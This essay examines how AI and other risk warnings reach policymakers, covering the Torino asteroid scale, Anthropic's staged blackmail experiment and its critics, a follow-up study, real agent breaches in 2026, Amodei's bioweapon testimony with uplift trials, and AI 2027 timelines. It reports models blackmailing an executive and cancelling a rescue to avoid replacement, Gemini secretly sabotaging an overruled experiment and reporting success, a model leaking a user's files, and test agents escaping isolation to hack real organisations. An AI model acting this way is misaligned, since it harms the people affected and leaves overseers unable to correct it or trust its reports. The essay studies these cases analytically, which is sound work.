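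Richard Binzel, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been working on a way to show how serious the threat in such announcements was. His colleagues adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999 and named it the Torino scale. It runs from 0, for an object with practically no chance of doing damage, to 10, for a collision that is certain to happen and would threaten civilisation. Each number depends on both the probability of a collision and its energy. An asteroid that could destroy a city reaches level 3 if its chance of hitting is at least 1%. In 2005 astronomers changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from events "meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers", because the old wording had worried people about objects that only needed further observation.

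Congress became interested in the asteroid threat in 1994, when astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA accepted the goal of finding 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late. The survey greatly reduced the estimated danger. If an asteroid that size hits about every 500,000 years, the chance in any century is 1 in 5,000. Once astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and shown that none of those will hit this century, only the other 5% could still hit, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

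The search for asteroids suggests that measuring a risk well doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but didn't provide enough money to do it. By 2025 NASA had still found fewer than half of them. Its budget for the search in 2009 was about $4 million, less than 1% of what the government had agreed to pay for smallpox vaccine in 2001.

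The scale had its most public test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4 on 27 December, and a month later it reached level 3. These are NASA's estimates of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032:

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 January | just over 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
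| 24 February | 0.004% |

The estimates behaved as good estimates should, although to people following the news the danger seemed to grow until mid-February, when astronomers seemed to change their minds. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earths long, and that the Earth is on the line. The chance of a collision is 1%. If more observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1%. If the line then shrinks again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. If the estimates are sound, about 97 in every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss.

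Astronomers were also unsure of the asteroid's size. They first estimated that it was between 40 and 90 metres wide, because a small bright object and a large dark one look the same from a distance. Mass grows with the cube of the width, so the asteroid would have about 11 times as much energy at 90 metres as at 40. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured it at about 60 metres, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity.

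International groups had agreed in advance to issue a formal warning if an asteroid wider than 10 metres had a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The warning for 2024 YR4 went out two days after its chance of impact passed 1%. Because the threshold was already set, officials didn't have to debate whether 1% was frightening enough or find a famous person to explain the risk.

### How long the mistakes lasted

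Marsden's announcement in 1998 was as premature as Sagan's article in *Parade*, but astronomers used an old photograph to correct it within a day. In 1983 no existing record could settle how much smoke a burning city sends into the stratosphere. Other modellers took about three years to add the winds and oceans missing from the original model, and they still disagree about the fires.

Some estimates about smallpox were corrected faster than others. Within months of Dark Winter, researchers had used records of real outbreaks to publish lower estimates of how fast the disease would spread. Doctors noticed the vaccine's effects on the heart within weeks. But there were no records for estimating the chance of a smallpox attack, and twenty-five years without one have corrected that estimate only a little. If the chance had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 78% chance of no attack in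 that time.

An astronomer who exaggerates the danger from an asteroid can expect other astronomers to expose the mistake within days, using the same public data. But someone who exaggerates or plays down the danger of a terrorist attack may never be found out.

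## Is a staged demonstration of AI misbehaviour evidence?

In a staged demonstration, researchers put an AI system in a difficult situation designed to show that it can behave in a certain harmful way. The best known is an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which AI models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. Advocates include such demonstrations in their handouts for legislators, so it matters what the models did and how much anyone can conclude from it.

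### The executive's affair

A first version appeared in May 2025, in Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the testers gave the model access to a pretend company's emails, which showed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair. Headlines soon said that the model "will scheme".

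The fuller study in June covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others. Willison quotes much of it in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on his programming blog. Each model handled email for Summit Bridge, a fictional company. *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes the steps. The researchers told the models to promote American industrial competitiveness. The models then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that it would replace them immediately, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, was hiding an affair. Other messages ruled out milder options by saying that the people who could have stopped the replacement were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.

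The researchers counted a response as blackmail only if a second AI model classified it as an attempt and an automatic text check confirmed that a threat had gone to the right address. All 16 models attempted blackmail at least some of the time. In another scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The table gives the results for five models, with 100 runs of each scenario.

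| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Some models did much better in the server room. GPT-4.5 cancelled the rescue in 7% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The researchers were open about how artificial the setup was. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that they called the server-room scenario "highly improbable". They wrote that they had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models generally preferred ethical ways when they had them. They knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. They also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must later go off. A model that reads about an affair and little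 else may assume it is supposed to use the affair.

Any such experiment needs a control, so the researchers also tested the models without the threats to them and their goals. The models then behaved harmlessly, with one exception. In the server-room test, the researchers excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of rescues when Kyle posed no threat to it or its goals. So the models were responding to the threat or the goal conflict, not just making random mistakes.

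### What the experiment was for

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). The team wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk of misalignment.

That remark frankly describes an experiment chosen for its persuasive effect, but this doesn't make the results false. The models did write the threats, and Anthropic published the code, so anyone who distrusts the team's motives can run the test again. The remark does help explain why the team tested this situation. A story about an affair and a blackmail email is easy to repeat after a short meeting, even though the affair has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Researchers who mainly wanted to know how often AI agents misbehave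 would have started with ordinary office work.

Other members of the team may see the purpose differently. In 2025 Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, gave a more scientific purpose in reply to a critic who thought the exercise was a joke.

### Were the models only playing along?

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, called Anthropic's research "deeply, offensively unserious work", as thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. He had two main complaints. The first was that the scenario was so obviously contrived that a model trained to continue text plausibly would recognise a story heading for blackmail and supply the blackmail. The second was that Anthropic had not explained what real situation the story stood for, so nobody could tell whether a model would receive similar messages in real life, or whether its response would do any harm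 if it did.

Hubinger agreed that the setting was unrealistic. He said the aim was an existence proof, meaning a demonstration that there is at least one situation in which models behave this way. Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail people even in strange circumstances, and nobody had told these models to do it, so the training had failed. He argued that a model's belief that it is in a story would explain the blackmail but not excuse it. He described the work as an early step in a search for the most realistic scenario that still produces bad behaviour, starting from fictional scenarios that produce it and realistic ones that don't.

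Nostalgebraist then tested his own objection. He wrote three more realistic versions of the scenario and ran each ten times on Claude Opus 4. The company was now switching one of its products to a competitor's model, the staff behaved more professionally, and the suspicious rush was gone. The model blackmailed someone in only one of the 30 runs, but in about half it still schemed to stop the switch, for instance by telling other employees about the affair or inventing technical problems. This surprised him, and he found it much more alarming than Anthropic's results because he could imagine a real company sending a model similar messages.

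He then noticed a line in the model's instructions that asked it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When he deleted the line from one of his versions, the scheming disappeared in all ten runs, but the blackmail continued when he deleted it from Anthropic's original. Ten runs is a small number, but the result suggests that a single sentence can determine whether a model schemes, at least in some settings. Any one percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves in general. The result isn't very reassuring either, because a company could easily write such a sentence without realising its effect.

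The original study also produced evidence against the theory that the models were playing along. When the researchers asked Claude to decide whether the situation was real or a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If Claude had been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. But Claude reached these conclusions itself rather than being randomly assigned them, so whatever led it to call the situation real may also have led it to blackmail.

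A year later Anthropic's own researchers accepted much of the critic's explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, probably because it had learned from science fiction. Anthropic had trained it for safety almost entirely on conversations, not on tasks in which it could send emails or use other tools. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training it on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

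Nostalgebraist was largely right about why the models made threats, but Hubinger was right that the reason doesn't make the behaviour safe. If a company connects such a model to its real email account, any threat it writes will reach the executive, whether or not the model produced it as fiction.

### The chimpanzee who signed "water bird"

The most thorough criticism of this kind of research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written by 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests advanced models. The paper compares studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

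Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by two researchers, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The press and many scientists were thrilled. But the researchers who raised the apes were fond of them and had reputations to gain, and they recorded the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been giving unconscious cues. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

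Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and a habit of describing models as if they had human intentions. One of the most repeated anecdotes is that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

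They think the blackmail experiment shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but provides relatively little evidence of how inclined models are to do so or how common it would be in the real world. They compare the models to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't show what the actor wants or how the actor will behave offstage.

The comparison with the apes fits the anecdotes, but it fits the blackmail experiment less well. The complaint about missing controls mostly doesn't apply, since the researchers compared scenarios with and without a threat. A chimpanzee prompted by its trainer to make the right sign hasn't shown that it knows the language, but Anthropic was testing whether its safety training would hold when the situation pushed a model towards blackmail, so a strong push was part of the test. The actor comparison also has a weakness, because an actor's gun fires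 blanks, whereas an AI agent can have working tools.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* also argues that trying many framings shows which ones bring out dangerous behaviour and how hard it is to bring out. That is worth knowing even if no user would ever write the prompt, provided that researchers also report the framings that failed.

### Possible, common or catastrophic

A legislator who hears that an AI system resorted to blackmail could conclude that such behaviour is possible, that it happens often when people use these systems, or that it does, or will do, a great deal of harm. The experiment is excellent evidence for the first claim and weak evidence for the other two.

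The study's 96 blackmail threats in 100 runs are very strong evidence against the belief that safety training reliably prevents leading models from blackmailing people, because that result would have been almost impossible if the belief were true. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said the team went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to resort to blackmail, but the finished prompts then worked on other companies' models without any changes.

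To estimate how often it happens, one would need to know how often models meet such a situation:

blackmail attempts a year = tasks a year × share of tasks that resemble the scenario × blackmail rate in the scenario

The experiment measures only the last term. Suppose that companies give AI agents a billion tasks a year. If one task in a million resembles the scenario, a model with a rate of 96% would make 960 attempts a year. If one in a billion does, it would make about one, even though its rate is the same. A model with a rate of only 1% would make more attempts than Claude Opus 4 if the situations that set it off were a thousand times more common.

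The harm a threat does depends on how its target responds. Some executives would ignore it, some would call the police and a few would give in. Kyle was fictional, so the experiment can't show how a real executive would respond. Even successfully blackmailing one executive is far from disempowering humanity.

The legislator who thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control should therefore raise that estimate, but only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers who revised their prompts so many times had a 95% chance of finding a result like this if the catastrophe is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which raises 10% to about 12%. Someone who was optimistic because they were sure that safety training already worked should raise their estimate more.

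### What happens once everyone knows the test

Anthropic has largely trained the blackmail out of its newer models, and how it did so affects what a good result on the test now means. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training it on conversations in which the AI advised people on their own dilemmas worked at least as well, with far less data.

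They warn against training a model directly on scenarios like the ones in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained this way. So although Sonnet's near-perfect score was good evidence that it wouldn't blackmail Kyle, it didn't reliably predict how the model would behave in other situations.

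*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, reports the same problem after rerunning the blackmail and espionage scenarios. The models either refused or ran out of space while refusing, so there was no misbehaviour for the researchers' own safety method to reduce. They concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. Sceptics can't fairly cite these refusals as proof that the danger has passed, because a model that had merely become familiar with this kind of test would also refuse. It would also be misleading for advocates to tell a minister in late 2026 that AI systems resort to blackmail 96% of the time, because that figure comes from one model in one invented situation in spring 2025.

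Anthropic's researchers changed their approach in a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). They devised workplace scenarios where a failure would matter and ran them with an automated auditor, an AI system that plays the users, colleagues and computers around the model over a long series of exchanges. After reading the transcripts, they ran selected scenarios 20 times on each model. One member of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, where researchers had written the ape comparison the year before.

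They found four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. None is as vivid as blackmail, but they are closer to the work companies now give AI agents. In the code-changing case, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research assistant on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. It objected to an experiment because it thought the procedure would leave a model unable to withdraw its consent. After the project leader overruled it, Gemini secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, reported that everything had gone well, and confessed only when the leader asked pointed questions.

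Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in 200 runs, although most sometimes blocked the experiment without permission and told the team. These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for how often Gemini hides its interference is about 34% to 74%, and a model that hid nothing in 20 runs might still hide interference up to 16% of the time.

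Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to mean anything. Lynch and colleagues chose as their main example a run in which it didn't mention a test, but they admit it may have noticed without saying so.

In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing startup mislead his investors and removed the record of a $35,000 payment to him, but finally refused to fake the board's approval. In another run it discovered the fraud and went too far the other way, leaking his files to a lawyer and warning the investors after he told it to stop. A legislator could learn more from these two runs than from the blackmail story. The first shows misuse, while in the second the model acted against its user for reasons many people would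 applaud.

The new study is more varied and somewhat more realistic than the old one, but it still can't be used to estimate how often such misbehaviour happens. The researchers say they were searching for failures and had adapted the scenarios to the models they were testing, so a low rate for some other model may only mean that they hadn't found its weak point. They say they want to give abstract fears a concrete form that developers can measure.

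### Incidents that nobody staged

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers knew of no case outside the laboratory, but by the following summer Lynch and colleagues could cite one that resembled blackmail. A volunteer who helps maintain widely used free software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One case doesn't show how common such attacks are, but nobody had set up the situation to leave the agent without alternatives.

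Much larger incidents followed in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, someone broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

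On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

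These incidents provide some of the evidence that the blackmail experiment lacked. The victims were real, and nobody had revised the scenario hundreds of times to get the result. The companies also had strong reasons to want to avoid such incidents. The incidents show that safeguards can fail in ordinary ways, through a mistake in setting up a test or a failure to keep agents separated. An official who had assumed that laboratories could safely contain their own experiments should now be much less confident.

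The incidents were not entirely natural, however. In both companies' cases the agents were taking part in hacking tests, so they had been told to attack something, and only their choice of target was unexpected. In a misconfigured test, a model might not have been able to tell that its target was real, which would make the incident more an accident with a dangerous tool than a rebellion. It would be more worrying if agents deliberately looked for a way around a test's limits, and METR's findings suggest that OpenAI's agents did. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This looks like the familiar problem of systems that pursue a high score by means nobody wanted. It supports the claim that training can produce such systems, but it is little evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

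The 700 agents were copying and encouraging one another, so their decisions were not independent. For estimating how often such attacks will occur, the episode counts as closer to one event than to 700. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble, which can't be determined from the incident reports alone.

The harm was modest compared with what politicians are warned about. People can want to prevent AI agents from breaking into companies without believing that AI will cause human extinction, and most of the measures that would help, such as better isolation and prompt reporting, would be worth taking even if nothing worse ever happened. How much the incidents raise the probability of a catastrophe depends on whether they are warning shots that lead people to fix the problem, as Carlsmith expected, or a sign that developers are losing the ability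 to contain the AI they build.

### How officials responded

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the Commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

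The White House preferred agreements to rules. In mid-September President Trump dismissed the idea of AI guardrails, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. Four days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord's purpose is in the title of the Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The next day New York's city council questioned people from the laboratories about the risks, including some who had recently left.

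The companies reacted too. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Later that month it paused the training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had also probed American government websites. Stopping work at considerable expense is better evidence that a company is worried than signing a statement. But the company may be worried about its customers, its legal position or the next hearing as much as about losing control of AI.

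Investigators can ask for information that staged demonstrations and company announcements normally omit: the number of tests in which agents stayed within their limits, unpublished near misses, and how long each breach went unnoticed. With those records, a senator could begin to estimate how often containment fails, which can't be estimated from 96 staged threats to a fictional executive.

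## How have AI warnings that reached policymakers held up?

Two warnings about AI that reached the top of the American government included dates, and enough time has passed to compare both with later evidence. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people to carry out a large biological attack. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and people may lose control of them. By the end of May, Vice-President JD Vance had said that he had read it.

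### Two to three years

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI risks by how soon they would arrive. He said bias and misinformation were already here, while autonomous systems that might threaten humanity as a whole were further off. He asked the senators to concentrate on the risks in between, especially those in biology.

Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply specialist knowledge that an attacker couldn't get from Google or a textbook. AI could supply some of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". But Amodei said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two or three years suggested a substantial risk that, without safeguards, they would supply everything that was missing.

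Amodei's warning was a conditional claim about what AI would be able to do, not a forecast of an attack. Others repeated it more loosely. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave Amodei's time frame as "in as little as two years".

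The extrapolation started from the growth of computing. Amodei suggested a rough measure:

power of an AI system = number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency of the algorithms

He thought the number of chips used to train a system was growing by 2 to 5 times a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year. Multiplying his low figures gives growth of about 5.7 times a year, and his high ones 20 times. At those rates, systems would become at least 32 times as powerful in two years, and perhaps 8,000 times in three. A senator could reasonably conclude that AI was about to improve a great deal, but neither figure measures how much a beginner could achieve in a laboratory with its help.

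The senators couldn't check the biology either. Amodei described Anthropic's findings only in outline and offered private briefings, which is sensible when the details might help an attacker. He said all the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. Their reaction is useful evidence if they were specialists who had examined the data, but not if they were mainly responding to a good presentation.

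### Why officials understood it

TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) describes alarm among both Democrats and Republicans. The danger was familiar, because American officials had worried about bioterrorism since the 1990s and had rehearsed it in exercises such as Dark Winter. It involved people misusing AI, so nobody had to accept a theory about AI systems having goals of their own. Amodei called it a "grave threat to U.S. national security", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. He proposed measures that security officials already understood, such as keeping advanced chips away from adversaries and testing AI models as carefully as cars or aeroplanes.

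Amodei explained why he emphasised this danger. He had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and he told the senators that the long-term risks were at least potentially real. But he said they were too abstract and distant to approach easily as policy, and that it might be best to work on nearer risks as practice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes him as saying the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

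An official has good reason to start with a danger that existing agencies can deal with. But the warning was easy to grasp because it involved a familiar villain and a short deadline, and it would have been just as easy to grasp if AI had been no use to a terrorist.

### Tests on paper

The first detailed criticism came in November 2023, when a pseudonymous blogger called 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*. The blogger checked the sources behind a policy paper that cited bioterrorism as a reason to restrict AI models that anyone can download, and found that most of those sources ultimately relied on a single experiment. The experiment had no control group, so nobody could tell whether people using a chatbot had learned more than they would have from a search engine. The best of the remaining evidence was Anthropic's, and outsiders couldn't see it.

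In January 2024 two organisations published studies with the comparison that had been missing, between people who had only the internet and people who also had an AI model. In one, RAND, an American research institute, asked small teams to plan a fictional attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts scored how workable each plan was, and there was no statistically significant difference between teams with the AI model and teams without it.

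OpenAI tested 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies fitted Amodei's statement that the systems of 2023 helped only a little, but they couldn't test his prediction about later systems.

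By 2025, a written test had given that prediction more support. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions they were given, which matched their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. But experts had written the questions, so the model received a clear technical description of each problem. A beginner might not know which details to include, and might not notice a wrong answer.

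Both companies then tightened their safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3. In July OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability. Each company called this a precaution. Neither had established that its model could give a beginner meaningful help towards a weapon, but neither could rule it out. That uncertainty is a good reason to add safeguards, but the safeguards are weak evidence that the danger is real, because a cautious company would add them whenever it was unsure.

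### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The best test so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and was under way two years after Amodei's testimony. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

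The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, three of which made up the core of a process for producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The judges did not know which participants had used AI. The table compares the results with what two groups had expected.

| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
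| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence, so the difference between the groups means very little. The work was surprisingly hard for everyone.

The AI group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so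 it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes on a harder task that required exact technical details. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

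The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the trial's funding and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum was consulted on some aspects of the study, but Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design. The AI companies would presumably welcome a reassuring result, but random assignment and blind judging left little room for anyone to bias the outcome.

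### Why the result doesn't settle the question

With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI doubles the odds, a trial like this one would therefore find no significant effect 64% of the time. If AI makes no difference, it would find none about 95% of the time. For the claim that AI doubles a beginner's odds,

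likelihood ratio = 0.64 / 0.95 ≈ 0.67

An official who thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.27 / 0.95, or about 0.28, and the probability falls from 50% to about 22%. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues' result also counts against the most alarming reading of Amodei's warning, that within two years AI would fill in everything a beginner was missing. Of the 77 people who had AI, 73 failed to complete the core tasks. But Amodei's two years ran until July 2026, and companies released much more capable models before then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Someone with scientific training might also get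 much more out of the same models, because they could ask better questions and catch mistakes.

A positive result wouldn't have confirmed the warning either. The researchers provided a working laboratory and its supplies and tested the tasks separately, so success wouldn't have shown that someone could carry out an attack.

The help that an AI system gives someone who wants to do harm is called uplift, and on its own it can't show how many extra attacks to expect. That also depends on how many people try and how likely they are to succeed without AI:

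extra successes = people who try × chance of success without AI × (uplift − 1)

If ten people try over a decade and each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI, a 1.4-fold uplift would add 10 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.04, expected successes. If each person's chance without AI were one in a million, the same uplift would add almost nothing. The trial helps to estimate the uplift, but no comparable experiment estimates how many people would try.

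Years without an attack wouldn't show that Amodei was wrong, because he had warned of what might happen without safeguards, and the companies introduced safeguards. We would expect no attacks if the safeguards worked, but also if there had never been much danger.

### What kind of document *AI 2027* is

*AI 2027* covers much more than the one capability Amodei described to senators, and it does so month by month. In *The AI 2027 Report*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the scenario their "best guess", informed by trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good at writing code and then at AI research. During 2027, the systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence.

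The story then splits into two versions. In one, people tame the superintelligence, but it changes every aspect of society (Douthat, 2025, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*). In the other, it escapes their control. The group published the story alongside forecasting models that estimate when each stage might arrive.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors writes that a reader who didn't notice the forecast's date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. This is some evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts AI well. But a record of all his forecasts would be stronger evidence than one success chosen afterwards, because people seldom become known for predictions that went badly.

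The scenario *AI 2027* soon reached the White House. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) and Vice-President Vance shortly afterwards. TheZvi's *AI #117* quotes Vance as saying, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) states that he read it.

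It is less clear how *AI 2027* affected Vance's views. In the same conversation, he told Douthat that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and did not think millions of truck drivers would lose their jobs. He was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and about a world with no cybersecurity. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Nobody had asked him this before he read *AI 2027*, so reading it may have made him less dismissive of a pause, or he may have given the same answer anyway.

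### The arguments over its timeline

A coherent story can feel more probable than it is, so the models behind it matter a great deal. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* compares the *AI 2027* models to the budgets that city politicians draw up for a new railway. Supporters assume that many people will switch from cars to trains and opponents assume that few will, so each side's budget supports what that side already wanted. One commenter objected that the critique identified no specific flaw in the models.

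Another blogger, titotal, had done so in June 2025. One of titotal's main objections was to the way the group extrapolated METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task an AI system can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for all the doublings is then

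5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last, this happens after 100 months. The result depends heavily on how much the trend accelerates, which is very hard to measure, and much less on how capable today's systems are.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since conceded some of this. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, because people disagree about the acceleration and nobody knows what horizon would amount to fully automated coding. They now give most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

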